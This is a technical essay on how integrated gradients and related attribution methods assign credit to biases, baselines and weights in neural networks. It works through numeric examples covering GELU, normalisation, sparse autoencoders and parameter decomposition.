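The formula in Bushnaq and colleagues' paper applies the activation function to the whole vector, including the constant. With GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU used in GPT-2, the constant would fall from 1 to 0.84 after one layer, 0.67 after two and 0.50 after three, so the biases in the fourth layer would have half their proper strength. Code therefore has to bypass the activation function for the constant.

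Even after folding, a sigmoid layer doesn't return zero at zero input, because a sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its weighted sum is zero. Apollo's post mentions this as a possible difficulty with a zero baseline. One remedy is to rewrite the sigmoid of z as 0.5 + 0.5 × tanh(z/2). The tanh term is zero when z is zero, and the next layer can absorb the constant 0.5 into its biases, which are then folded into its weights.

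GELU does return zero at zero, so the full integral still gives complete scores. The single-gradient shortcut is only approximate, though Bushnaq and colleagues found it accurate enough to use throughout. How good it is depends on the neuron's weighted sum, including the bias:

| Weighted sum | GELU output | Total from one gradient |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.16 | +0.08 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 3.04 |

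The error is about 1% at a weighted sum of 3, where GELU is almost a straight line. At 1, the total is 29% too high. At −1, it has the wrong sign, because GELU dips below zero and then rises back towards it as the weighted sum becomes more negative. These errors are small in absolute terms, so they may barely affect a ranking of the strongest connections. For a neuron close to its threshold, though, integrating would be safer.

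Srinivas and Fleuret restore the total without integrating. They subtract gradient times input from the activation function's output and score the difference separately, as an "implicit bias". For GELU at an input of 1, this is 0.84 − 1.08 = −0.24. The sum is then exact for any activation function, but unlike an ordinary bias, the implicit bias changes with the input.

Attention layers also output zero when their input is zero, once their biases are folded into the weights. An attention head takes a weighted average of vectors called values, using attention weights that depend on scores computed from the activations. When the input is zero, the head weights all positions equally and every value is zero, so the average is zero. The layer is not homogeneous, because the scores are products of two quantities that both shrink along the path.

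Suppose an attention head attends to two positions with scores 2 and 0 and values 1 and 0. Its output is 0.88, but the attributions from a single gradient add up to 1.30. This total is 48% too high because the gradient also includes how quickly the attention to the first position is growing.

### Layer normalisation near zero

Transformers normalise their activations before most layers. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of the activation vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Many recent models use a simpler version, RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both add a tiny number ε before taking the square root, to avoid dividing by zero.

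Doubling all the activations also doubles the number that normalisation divides them by, so the result stays the same. Normalisation is therefore homogeneous of degree 0, apart from the effect of ε. This is awkward for IG from a zero baseline, because nearly all of the output's change from zero to its final value happens while the activations are still close to zero.

RMSNorm with ε = 0.00001 maps the vector (1, 1) almost exactly to itself. On the straight path from zero to (1, 1), the input at fraction a is (a, a), and each entry of the output is a/√(a² + ε). This is already 0.95 when a = 0.01, so 95% of the change in the output happens in the first 1% of the path.

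Evenly spaced steps approximate this very poorly. With 50 steps and the slope measured at the end of each one, the scores add up to about 3% of the correct total. The trapezoidal rule includes the enormous slope at zero and gives about 3.2 times the correct total. The completeness check would reveal both errors, and adding enough steps would fix them.

Even the exact scores depend on ε, a number that programmers added for numerical safety. For the first entry of the output, which equals 1, the first activation scores 3.7 and the second scores −2.7. Reducing ε to 0.000001 changes the output by less than 0.001%, but the scores become 4.3 and −3.3. By the formula for homogeneous functions with k = 0, the slopes grow like 1/a towards the baseline. The integral of 1/a from 0 to 1 is infinite, so the scores are finite only because of ε.

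Bushnaq and colleagues split layer normalisation into two steps to make the graph of connections between features easier to read. The first step, "ln in", computes the variance and adds it to the activation vector as an extra feature. The second, "ln out", uses this feature to normalise the others. In ordinary layer normalisation, every activation affects the variance and the variance affects every output, so the graph connects every input to every output. After the split, most features connect only to their own normalised versions, and the remaining connections go through the variance feature.

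The split also makes the path from zero much better behaved. Applying it to the RMSNorm example, with the mean square in place of the variance, gives the following scores for the first output entry:

| Step | Scores |
|---|---|
| Computing the mean square, 1 | 0.5 for each activation |
| Dividing by its square root | 2 for the first activation, −1 for the mean square |
| Both steps combined | 1.5 for the first activation, −0.5 for the second |

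The combined scores add up to 1 and hardly depend on ε. They are smaller because the path is different. In the dividing step, the mean square is a separate feature, so it shrinks in proportion to a, whereas the true mean square of the shrunken activations would be proportional to a². The output is therefore roughly √a times its final value, or about 10% of it at a = 0.01. This works only if the extra feature holds the variance or the mean square. If it held the standard deviation, the activations and the divisor would shrink at the same rate, and the jump near zero would return.

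The single-gradient shortcut gives 1 and −0.5 for the dividing step, half the correct values, because the step is homogeneous of degree 1/2. The shortcut halves every score in the step, so their ranking doesn't change, but comparisons with other layers would be wrong. The constant coordinate has to stay out of all these calculations, because including an extra 1 in the variance would change what the network computes.

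These difficulties come from the zero baseline. A path between the activations on two similar sentences normally stays well away from zero, in a region where normalisation is much smoother.

### Which models still have biases

GPT-2, the larger of the two language models in Bushnaq and colleagues' paper, has biases in all the linear layers of its attention and MLP blocks. Many developers later dropped them. Google left biases out of PaLM in 2022. Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 have none in their attention or MLP layers, and neither does Mistral 7B. Alibaba kept them in Qwen2.5 only in the layers that compute attention queries, keys and values, and removed those too in Qwen3.

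OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models from August 2025 have biases in both attention and MLP layers, so the trend toward omitting biases isn't universal. Developers of the leading closed models generally don't publish such details.

A linear layer without biases returns zero at zero input, so there is nothing to fold, but the single-gradient shortcut can still give the wrong total. The MLPs in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models pass one weighted sum through SiLU and multiply the result by a second weighted sum. If the first sum is 3 and the second is 2, the output is 5.7, but gradient times activation gives a total of 12.2. This is about twice the output because the unit behaves roughly like a function of degree 2.

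GPT-2 also has biases outside its linear layers. Its layer normalisation multiplies each normalised activation by a learned gain and then adds a learned bias. The next linear layer can absorb both, and its resulting bias is then folded into its weights as usual. RMSNorm, which the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models use, has a gain but no bias.

Using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to study a model also introduces biases. In a common design, the encoder adds a bias to each feature's weighted sum before applying ReLU, and the decoder adds another bias to the sum of the feature directions. The decoder outputs its bias even when every feature is off, so the features' scores can account only for the rest of the reconstructed activation, unless a constant coordinate carries the decoder bias.

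Some SAEs replace ReLU with JumpReLU, which returns its input unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 1 and an input of 3, the output is 3, but IG from zero gives the input a score of 2, because the gradient does not include the jump at the threshold. Folding can also fix this, by multiplying the threshold by the constant coordinate. The input and the threshold then shrink together, so the feature stays on along the whole path and the input gets a score of 3.

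## The baseline, and how much credit a bias receives

Folding biases into the weights adds a constant coordinate to every layer, and that coordinate also needs a baseline. Researchers at Apollo Research mostly used zero for simplicity, but they doubted whether the bias should start at zero along with everything else, and they wrote that they had no principled way of choosing.

Setting the constant to 0 in the baseline treats the biases as if they came with the input, so they can receive credit. The constant is 1 on every real input, and using 1 in the baseline as well treats the biases as part of the network.

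### Starting the constant at 0 or at 1

If the constant's baseline is 1, it stays at 1 along the whole path, so its score is zero. The layer therefore keeps its ordinary biases throughout, and the other variables get the same scores as they would without folding.

If the constant starts at 0, it grows together with the activations. At a fraction a of the way, the layer computes act(aWx + ab), which is the original layer with every bias multiplied by a. The gradients at the halfway point are therefore those of a network whose biases are half their trained values.

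Baselines between 0 and 1 are possible too. These are the scores for the neuron ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1), with x₁ and x₂ starting at zero:

| Constant starts at | x₁ | x₂ | Constant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 2 |

All three rows add up to the output, so we can't use completeness to choose between them unless the bias is positive. With a bias of +1, for example, the neuron outputs 4, but the rows add up to 4, 3.5 and 3. When the other variables start at zero, a neuron with bias b outputs ReLU(b × c′) at the baseline, where c′ is the constant's starting value. This is zero for both positive and negative biases only if c′ = 0. So the scores account for the whole activation of every neuron only if the constant starts at 0, which means accepting the untrained networks along the path.

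In a ReLU network, the folded path shrinks the input and the biases by the same factor, so each point on the path repeats the original computation on a smaller scale. Grabska-Barwińska broke most image classifiers by setting their biases to zero, but she did not scale down the input images.

### Saturation returns

Starting the constant at 0 also brings back the saturation problem. In the example of 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, folding puts both biases on the constant c, so the function becomes c − ReLU(c − x). The two paths look like this:

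| Fraction of the path | Constant fixed at 1: x, c | Output | Constant from 0: x, c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2, 1 | 1 | 2, 1 | 1 |

With the constant c fixed at 1, x starts below this threshold, and the output rises until x reaches it. If c instead starts at 0, x is twice as large as c at every point after the start, so the ReLU is off the whole way and the output is just c. The slope is 0 for x and 1 for c, so x scores 0 and c scores 1. Sundararajan and colleagues designed IG to avoid this result.

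Folded IG still technically satisfies the axiom of sensitivity (a), because the axiom applies only when the input and baseline differ in one variable, and after folding they differ in two. This seems like a loophole, since only x can vary in practice.

The folded scores also jump when the ReLU turns off. At x = 0.99 the ReLU is on, the output is c − (c − x) = x, and x scores 0.99. At x = 1.01 the ReLU is off, x scores 0, and the constant scores 1. The output has changed by 0.01, but all of the credit has moved from x to the constant. Unfolded IG gives x a score of 0.99 at the first input and 1 at the second.

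Averaging over many inputs, as Apollo does, partly corrects this. Suppose x is 0.5 on half the inputs and 2 on the other half. The folded scores for x are 0.5 and 0, with a root mean square of 0.35, so the connection still appears in the graph. Unfolded scores would give 0.79, more than twice as much. If x is above 1 on every input in the dataset, the connection disappears.

### Gradient times input, and the rest to the constant

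The same rule applies to every ReLU network. Each input's score is its gradient times its value, and the constant's score is the rest of the output. Near a given point, the network equals a linear formula w·x + β, where w is the gradient and β is the constant's score. For the two-neuron network at (3, 1), the formula is 3x₁ − 3x₂ + 1.

| Two-neuron network at (3, 1) | x₁ | x₂ | Constant | Total |
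|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfolded | 5.4 | −2.4 | – | 3 |
| Folded, constant from 0 | 9 | −3 | 1 | 7 |

Neuron 1 is on for only the last 40% of the unfolded path, so the first row has smaller scores. That row's total is 3 because the network already outputs 4 at the baseline.

We can recover the local formula from the folded scores by dividing each input's score by the input's value: 9/3 = 3 and −3/1 = −3, with 1 left over. This doesn't work for the unfolded scores, because they average slopes along the path from the baseline. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) proves the general result that if no input is zero and the network isn't at a kink, the scores with a bias column determine exactly how the network behaves near those input values.

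Armenta arranges the numbers in a "knowledge matrix", which has one row per class, one column per input and a last column for all the biases together. Each row adds up to the network's score for that class. For ReLU networks, the matrix equals gradient times input plus the bias column, so it is folded IG from a zero baseline for every class at once. Armenta doesn't claim to be the first to split the score this way. His new result is that two networks have the same matrix at an input whenever they compute the same function near it, even if their architectures differ.

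In a ReLU network, the scores from folding don't depend on where the biases sit, except at kinks. Let F(x, c) be the network with all its biases multiplied by c. Then F(x, c) = c × F(x/c, 1) for c > 0, so the original function determines the folded one. To see the exception, consider ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x) + 1, which equals x everywhere. At x = 1, both ReLUs are exactly at their thresholds and software takes both slopes to be zero, so the constant receives all the credit. In a network that returns x directly, x receives all of it.

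With other activation functions, the protection fails more widely. GELU(x + 1) and GELU(x + GELU(1)/0.84) are the same function of x, up to rounding, because GELU(1) is 0.84. After folding, the constant 1 increases gradually from its baseline, and the inner GELU makes the second version's bias increase nonlinearly. At x = 1, the first version gives x a score of 0.98 and the second gives it 0.96. Even this small difference violates implementation invariance, which requires the scores to be equal.

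### One score for many biases

Srinivas and Fleuret reached the same split from an impossibility result. They wanted scores to satisfy both completeness and what they call weak dependence, which means the scores depend only on the local linear formula. They proved that assigning one score to each input cannot satisfy both properties in general.

Their example against IG is a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of zero, IG gives these scores:

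| Input | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

The function is 3x₁ + x₂ at all three points, yet x₂ looks more important at the first, and x₁ at the last. The example is slightly unfair because this function jumps to 0 when only one input exceeds 1, which no ReLU network can do. But a milder form of the same effect occurs whenever the straight path passes through regions with different slopes. This is a fault only if we want to know about the slopes at the input rather than the rise from the baseline.

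Their alternative, full-gradients, avoids the impossibility result by keeping the separate bias scores that folding merges, such as the −3 and 4 in the two-neuron network. In a network with thousands of biases, a constant's score of 1 could be the sum of contributions of 1,000 and −999.

The separate scores are also easier to visualize. In a convolutional network, each filter applies its bias at every position in the image, and each position gets its own score, so a filter's scores form a map. Srinivas and Fleuret take the maps for all filters and layers, along with the map for the inputs, convert their values to absolute values, rescale each map to lie between 0 and 1, and add the maps together. They call the result FullGrad. Because of the absolute values and rescaling, its values no longer add up to the network's output.

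Scoring biases also reveals changes to a network that would otherwise leave the attributions the same. In the network w₁ × ReLU(w₀x + b₀) + b₁, raising b₁ from 0 to 100 changes every output but no gradient. Gradient times input therefore stays the same, and so does unfolded IG, because b₁ is present at both ends of the path and cancels in the difference.

### An exact shortcut for smooth activations

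Armenta's matrix also adds up exactly for networks without ReLUs, because he replaces each neuron's slope with act(z)/z, where z is the neuron's weighted sum including the bias. This is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the neuron's point on the activation curve.

In a folded layer, the weighted sum at a fraction a of the path is az. If act(0) = 0, the average slope along the path is

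∫₀¹ act′(az) da = act(z)/z

The chord therefore gives the exact folded IG scores for a single layer without any integration. For GELU at z = −1, where a single gradient gave a total with the wrong sign, the chord of 0.16 gives the correct total of −0.16. A backward pass that used chords instead of slopes would give the exact layer-to-layer scores for an MLP, with about as much computation as the single-gradient approximation. This wouldn't work for attention or normalisation, because their nonlinearities don't act on each value separately.

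### Sending the credit back to the inputs

A single score for the constant can carry a surprising amount of information. Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019), in *Bias Also Matters*, trained image classifiers, wrote each one as w·x + β at every test image, and then classified the images with only one of the two parts. Their accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Dataset | Trained without biases | Trained with biases | w·x only | β only |
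|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.0 | 90.9 | 71.5 | 62.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.8 | 66.8 | 40.3 | 36.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.1 | 94.7 | 76.1 | 24.6 |

The last two columns show the inputs' total credit under folding and the constant's credit. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, choosing a class by the constant's scores alone is right 62% of the time. The constant's credit depends on which neurons the picture turns on, but folded scores don't show which pixels turned them on.

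Wang, Zhou and Bilmes therefore pass the biases' credit back to the inputs. Their algorithm, bias backpropagation, starts at the last layer and divides that layer's bias among the neurons that feed into it. It adds each neuron's share to the bias credit from that neuron's own layer, divides the sum among the neurons that feed into that one, and continues down to the pixels. The pixels' shares add up exactly to β.

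Several rules can divide a bias among the incoming terms. One treats a negative bias as a correction for terms that were too large, so it assigns most of the bias to the largest terms. The shares are proportional to exp(wᵢxᵢ) when the bias is negative and exp(−wᵢxᵢ) when it is positive. For ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1), the incoming terms are 2 and 1. The rule assigns 73% of the bias of −1 to the first and 27% to the second, leaving x₁ with 1.27 and x₂ with 0.73.

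These numbers are close to the unfolded IG scores of 1.33 and 0.67, and that isn't a complete accident. For a single ReLU neuron with a negative bias b and incoming terms that add up to S, the neuron is on for a fraction (S + b)/S of the unfolded path. The score of input i is therefore

wᵢxᵢ × (S + b)/S = wᵢxᵢ + b × wᵢxᵢ/S

Unfolded IG already distributes a negative bias among the inputs' scores in proportion to their terms, but it leaves a positive bias out of the scores because it is part of the output at the baseline.

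The proportional division looks better to me than the exponential one, because the exponential rule depends on the scale of the numbers, which violates linearity. If we multiply both weights and the bias by 10, the output is ten times as large, and the scores should be too. But under the exponential rule, the larger term now receives nearly the whole bias, and both inputs score about 10 instead of 12.7 and 7.3.

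Wang, Zhou and Bilmes took the 10% of pixels with the highest bias attribution in ImageNet images and report that 55% to 59% of them did not stand out in the gradient-based map. They present this as evidence that their maps add something. If standing out means being in the gradient-based map's own top 10%, two unrelated maps would disagree on 90% of those pixels, so the two kinds of map overlap considerably.

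### Training without biases

Another way to avoid the problem is to have no biases to credit. The researchers behind *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* trained three ImageNet classifiers with and without them, and measured how often the correct label was among the top five guesses:

| Network | With biases | Without biases | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 0.67 |
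| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 0.19 |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 1.44 |

Removing the biases raised ResNet-50's error rate on ImageNet from 7.44% to 8.88%, or by almost a fifth, though the researchers who removed them describe the loss of accuracy as marginal. The smaller networks that Wang, Zhou and Bilmes trained lost 3.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.0 on CIFAR-100, but only 0.6 on Fashion-MNIST. The ImageNet researchers recommend a trial run before anyone relies on removing biases.

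In return, removing the biases makes the single-gradient shortcut exact, which matters most when the attribution scores are part of the training objective. Training ResNet-50 with expected gradients took about 130 times as long when each score used 32 baseline samples, roughly the number needed to match the single-gradient scores in a smaller experiment on medical data. Contrast also doesn't affect a bias-free classifier's predictions, because dimming an image multiplies all the class scores by the same number and leaves their ranking unchanged. The ordinary AlexNet, which has biases, lost a lot of accuracy on low-contrast images.

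But saturation can occur without biases. The function x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁) has none, and at (2, 1), where it outputs 1, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₂. If x₂ is nearly always 1, this matches the earlier saturation example, with an input replacing the constant. The same researchers suspect that bias-free networks learn to build a substitute bias by averaging over a layer. The substitute's credit would then go to ordinary-looking neurons, which is arguably harder to interpret than credit to a labelled constant.

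Only people who train their own networks can choose to leave out biases. Someone studying an existing model can't remove its biases without changing the model they want to explain.

### Centring and the input-shift test

The constant's credit also depends on where we put the zero of the other variables. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both have a mean of 0.5 and we centre them. The neuron ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) becomes ReLU(2u₁ + u₂ + 0.5), where uᵢ = xᵢ − 0.5. When x₁ and x₂ are both 1, u₁ and u₂ are both 0.5, and the neuron still outputs 2. Folded IG gives 1 to the first input, 0.5 to the second and 0.5 to the constant, whereas before centring it gave them 2, 1 and −1.

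The constant now raises the output instead of lowering it, although the neuron responds to every input exactly as before. In general, centring replaces the bias b with b + Σ wᵢmᵢ, where mᵢ is the mean of input i. This is the neuron's weighted sum at the average input. A strong connection from the constant in Bushnaq and colleagues' graphs may therefore just mean that average activations raise the target.

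Centring is an instance of a test from Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They add a constant shift to a network's input and adjust the first layer's biases to cancel it, so the rest of the computation is unchanged. They argue that the attributions shouldn't change either, a requirement they call input invariance. Many methods failed the test, and on handwritten digits the researchers could choose the shift to produce misleading attributions.

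Whether IG passes depends on the baseline. The table applies the test to the same neuron at (1, 1):

| Inputs stored as | Method | x₁ | x₂ | Constant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | Unfolded, from 0 | 1.33 | 0.67 | – | 2 |
| x − 0.5 | Unfolded, from 0 | 1 | 0.5 | – | 1.5 |
| x − 0.5 | Unfolded, from −0.5 | 1.33 | 0.67 | – | 2 |
| x | Folded, all from 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| x − 0.5 | Folded, all from 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
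| x − 0.5 | Folded, inputs from −0.5 | 1.14 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 2 |

Unfolded IG fails the test if the baseline stays at zero, because zero now represents a different input. It passes if the baseline shifts with the data, as in the third row. For photographs, this means using the same black image in both versions, even if black is no longer encoded as 0. The test therefore shows a problem with careless choices of baseline more than with IG itself.

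Moving the inputs' baseline doesn't restore folded IG's original scores, as the last row shows, because the shift changes the bias, which is the constant's weight. Folded IG would pass only if the constant's baseline were 1, and then the constant would get no credit. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data to a standard form, which fixes the shift for some methods, but they found that this doesn't guarantee reliable attributions for other transformations. Armenta acknowledges the limitation, and his invariance results hold only for one fixed way of encoding the input.

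### Zero, mean and counterfactual baselines

The baselines of the other variables raise similar questions. Sarpong and Commey treat the baseline as one of five choices that define an attribution method. They list common baselines, including all zeros, the population mean, samples from the training data, and baselines specific to one kind of data, such as a blurred photograph or a paraphrased sentence.

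A baseline of zero has a clear meaning for a sparse-autoencoder feature or a neuron after a ReLU, because both are off at zero. Zero has no such meaning for an entry of the residual stream, and the normalisation that follows makes the path from zero badly behaved. A zero baseline also tends to give activations close to zero a low score, even when their low value is what matters, just as a black baseline does with black pixels.

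Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a neutral baseline, one where the network's output is close to zero. A folded ReLU network always outputs zero at the all-zero baseline, because that baseline sets the constant input to zero too. But this is true whatever the network's weights are, so it isn't evidence that an all-zero activation vector is neutral for the network we are studying.

A mean baseline is a more typical starting point, but it creates the mismatch between layers that Apollo noticed. In the earlier example, x was −1 or 1 equally often. At x = 1, x got a score of 1 for its effect on the neuron h = ReLU(x), although h was only 0.5 above its mean. The error grows when we trace credit back through the layers. If the next layer computes y = 4h, then y is 2 above its mean and h gets a score of 2, but x gets a score of 4.

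Folding doesn't fix this, but expected gradients do if we average the scores over baselines instead of averaging the baselines. Starting from x = −1, the neuron rises from 0 to 1 and x gets 1. Starting from x = 1, nothing changes and x gets 0. The average is 0.5, which is the neuron's distance from its mean. Each baseline is a real input with its own run through the network, so the activations at different layers are always consistent with each other. This method takes more computation, and its answer mixes many comparisons.

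Some papers try to derive the baseline from a principle. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) starts from the idea that a baseline should be uninformative and proposes a uniform baseline with maximum entropy. The paper uses the same baseline in its ablation test, which may skew the evaluation in the baseline's favour. We might also reasonably want a baseline to give a neutral output or to be a typical activation, and these requirements can lead to different baselines.

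A counterfactual baseline, such as the activations on "The teacher" when the input is "The teachers", narrows the general question to a specific one. The two inputs differ in the property under study, so the scores exclude everything the inputs share.

The biases receive no credit, whether or not they are folded into the weights, because the constant coordinate is 1 in both runs, so its distance and score are both zero. In a linear layer, the bias cancels: (Wh + b) − (Wh′ + b) = W(h − h′). The sums of the scores also match from layer to layer without folding when the network has nonlinear layers, as they do for any baseline taken from a run of the network.

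Although a bias receives no credit, it still affects the inputs' scores because it sets the threshold at which the neuron turns on. Suppose the neuron ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) receives (1, 1) on the actual input and (0, 0.5) on the counterfactual one. Its weighted sum plus bias goes from −0.5 to 2, so the neuron is on for 80% of the path. The change in x₁ gets 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and the change in x₂ gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which add up to the neuron's change of 2. With a bias of 0, the neuron would be on for the whole path and the scores would be 2 and 0.5.

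Using a counterfactual input as the baseline only works if a suitable one exists. Many features have no obvious opposite, and the two sentences have to line up word by word. The scores also measure only the difference between the original and counterfactual runs. If the model relies on the word "The" in both sentences to predict that a noun's verb will follow, "The" gets no credit as an input, even though it matters to the prediction.

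## Attributing outputs to weights instead of activations

A network's weights hold everything it learned in training and, unlike its activations, stay the same for every input. Some researchers therefore divide the output among the weights, or among groups of weights. Integrated gradients then varies the weights along a path while the input stays fixed, so it needs baseline weights instead of a baseline input. The simplest baseline sets every weight to zero.

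### A path from zero weights

Let θ be the list of all the network's weights and biases, and let F(x; θ) be its output for input x. The IG score of weight i is

IGᵢ(x) = θᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂θᵢ (x; aθ) da

This is the usual formula with weights in place of inputs. Completeness now means that the scores add up to F(x; θ) − F(x; 0), the trained network's output minus its output on the same input with all weights set to zero. A ReLU network with zero weights outputs zero, so the scores add up to the whole output. If the output is instead the probability of one of ten classes, the network with zero weights outputs 0.1, and the scores add up to the trained network's probability minus 0.1.

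The formula also works for groups of weights. Suppose we write θ as a sum of vectors, each with as many entries as θ. To score a vector, we multiply each entry by the average slope for the corresponding weight and add the results. Because the vectors add up to θ, their scores add up to the same total however we split the weights.

For example, let F = w₂ × ReLU(w₁x), with w₁ = 3, w₂ = 2 and x = 1. The output is the product of the two weights, 6. As in the earlier product example, IG gives each weight a score of 3, and gradient times weight gives each a score of 6.

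This factor of two comes from the number of layers. If we multiply every weight in a bias-free ReLU network by a, the first layer's output scales by a. The second layer's input and weights are both scaled by a, so its output scales by a². After L layers the factor is aᴸ, which makes the network homogeneous of degree L in its weights. By the rule for homogeneous functions, IG equals gradient times weight divided by L.

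In a deep network, almost all the credit comes from the end of the path. With ten layers, the output at the halfway point is about 0.1% of its final value, and half the output appears in the last 7% of the path.

Every layer also gets the same total attribution. The output is proportional to each layer's weights when the other layers stay fixed, so gradient times weight adds up to the full output in every layer, and IG gives each layer 1/L of the output in a network with L layers. You can use the scores to compare weights within a layer, but not to compare layers by their totals.

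### What biases do to the shortcut

A bias in the first layer causes no problem because it scales by the same factor as the weighted sum it is added to. In the second layer, the bias scales by a while the weighted sum scales by a², so their ratio changes along the path.

With the same weights and input as before and b = −2, F = ReLU(w₂ × ReLU(w₁x) + b) outputs 4. Along the path, the output is ReLU(6a² − 2a), so the second neuron is off for the first third of the path. IG gives each weight 2.67 and the bias −1.33. Multiplying each parameter by its gradient and dividing by 2 gives 3, 3 and −1, which add up to 5 instead of 4.

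Folding the bias into the weight matrix restores homogeneity only if the row that carries the constant coordinate also shrinks. If the 1 in that row stays fixed, the bias still contributes −2a. If it shrinks too, the second layer receives a constant of a and multiplies it by a bias of −2a. The output along the path is then 6a² − 2a² = 4a², so the shortcut is exact again.

| Method | w₁ | w₂ | Bias | Carrying weight | Total |
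|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, ordinary bias starting at zero | 2.67 | 2.67 | −1.33 | – | 4 |
| IG, ordinary bias fixed at −2 | 2 | 2 | – | – | 4 |
| Gradient times weight ÷ 2, ordinary bias | 3 | 3 | −1 | – | 5 |
| IG, folded bias, carrying row also starting at zero | 3 | 3 | −1 | −1 | 4 |

In the last row, half of the bias's credit goes to the carrying weight, which is fixed at 1 and not trained. In a ten-layer network, a bias in the last layer would get only a tenth of its credit, and the rest would go to nine carrying weights. Anyone who wants a score for that bias has to add these shares back.

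The rule doesn't hold for transformers, even without biases. Their skip connections carry activations forward with a fixed weight of 1, which doesn't shrink with the trained weights. Normalisation also makes the output jump when the weights are close to zero, as it did when the activations were close to zero. For these networks, a path from zero weights needs the full integral and probably many steps.

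### Averaging near the trained weights

Most points on the path from zero to the trained weights are networks that training did not produce. In *Explaining Model Parameters Using the Product Space*, Payne, Patrick and Fernandez average each weight's slope over a sample of training images and over random weight values in a ball around the trained ones, instead of using the path. They object that conductance and its equivalent, neuron integrated gradients, "completely ignore the parameter space", because those methods follow activations while keeping the weights fixed.

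The averages don't add up to the output, since there is no baseline and no factor for distance. Payne and colleagues instead judged them by pruning, setting the highest-ranked weights and biases to zero. Performance fell faster than with random pruning at all three ball sizes they tried, both for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and for one trained on ImageNet.

They also pruned the weights that mattered most for one CIFAR-10 class. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell to zero for that class and was about 0.60 overall. If the overall figure is a simple average over the ten classes, the other nine averaged about 0.67, so the pruning probably hurt performance on them somewhat too.

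### Components that add up to the network

A single weight is rarely a meaningful unit, just as a single neuron usually isn't. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, therefore look for vectors of weights. They imagine a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be spread across several layers and together form one vector. Removing that vector should leave the output unchanged on inputs that don't involve the fact.

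Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), starts with a set of random vectors called parameter components, each as large as the network. Training adjusts the components to reduce three losses:

- The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between the sum of the components and the network's weights.
- The minimality loss compares the network's output with the output of a smaller sum, which contains only the components with the highest attributions for the current inputs.
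- The simplicity loss penalises components whose weight matrices have high rank, meaning that they read from and write to many independent directions.

The attribution of component c is

A_c(x) = √(average over outputs o of (Σᵢ ∂F_o/∂θᵢ × P_c,ᵢ)²)

Here P_c,ᵢ is the component's entry for weight i. The sum estimates how much output o would change if the component were removed. Squaring the sum discards its sign, so the attributions don't add up to the output.

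APD takes gradients only at the trained weights instead of using IG. Braun and colleagues wanted to know the effects of ablating components, but measuring them exactly would take a forward pass for every combination of components. Computing gradients at a single point takes one backward pass per output. For a network with 100 outputs, that is 100 backward passes per input, while IG with 50 steps would take 5,000. APD also has to recompute the attributions throughout training.

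They expect a single gradient to fail where the network saturates, for example when an attention head puts nearly all its attention on one position, and they suggest that IG might help. Whether it would depends on the network. In a bias-free ReLU network, IG from zero weights divides every component's gradient score by the number of layers, L, so the ranking would stay the same. In an attention layer, smaller weights spread the attention more evenly, so IG would pick up gradients that vanish at the trained weights.

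### How APD did on toy models

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks for which they had a good idea of the right answer. The first network uses a matrix W to compress five inputs into two numbers, from which it is meant to recover all five. This can work because few inputs are non-zero at the same time. Each input uses only its own column of W, so the right components are five matrices, each containing one column of W.

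APD found them, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 between a component's column and the true one, where 1 means the same direction. But the components were only 89% of the correct length. In a larger version, with 40 inputs and ten numbers, the similarity was 0.996 and the length 94%. Standard matrix factorisations such as singular value decomposition could not have succeeded, because they find at most two components in the smaller W.

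The second network computes x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons, so the functions have to share neurons. APD started with 130 components, because some stop being used during training, and found one for each of the 100 functions. To check them, the researchers removed half of the components at random. The output barely changed when they kept the components for the active inputs, but the error rose sharply when they removed those too. Some components also partly computed a second function, and this happened more often in a version that spread the 50 neurons over two layers.

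These results are encouraging for a method that isn't given the components in advance, but they took a lot of tuning. For the five-input network, APD needed attributions computed from the sum of the components instead of from the original network.

### Biases as a component that is always on

APD puts all the biases into one component that is active on every input, instead of decomposing them. Braun and colleagues chose this for simplicity, and note that biases could be folded into each weight matrix as an extra column and decomposed like other weights. They leave the bias component out when selecting the top components, and never ablate it.

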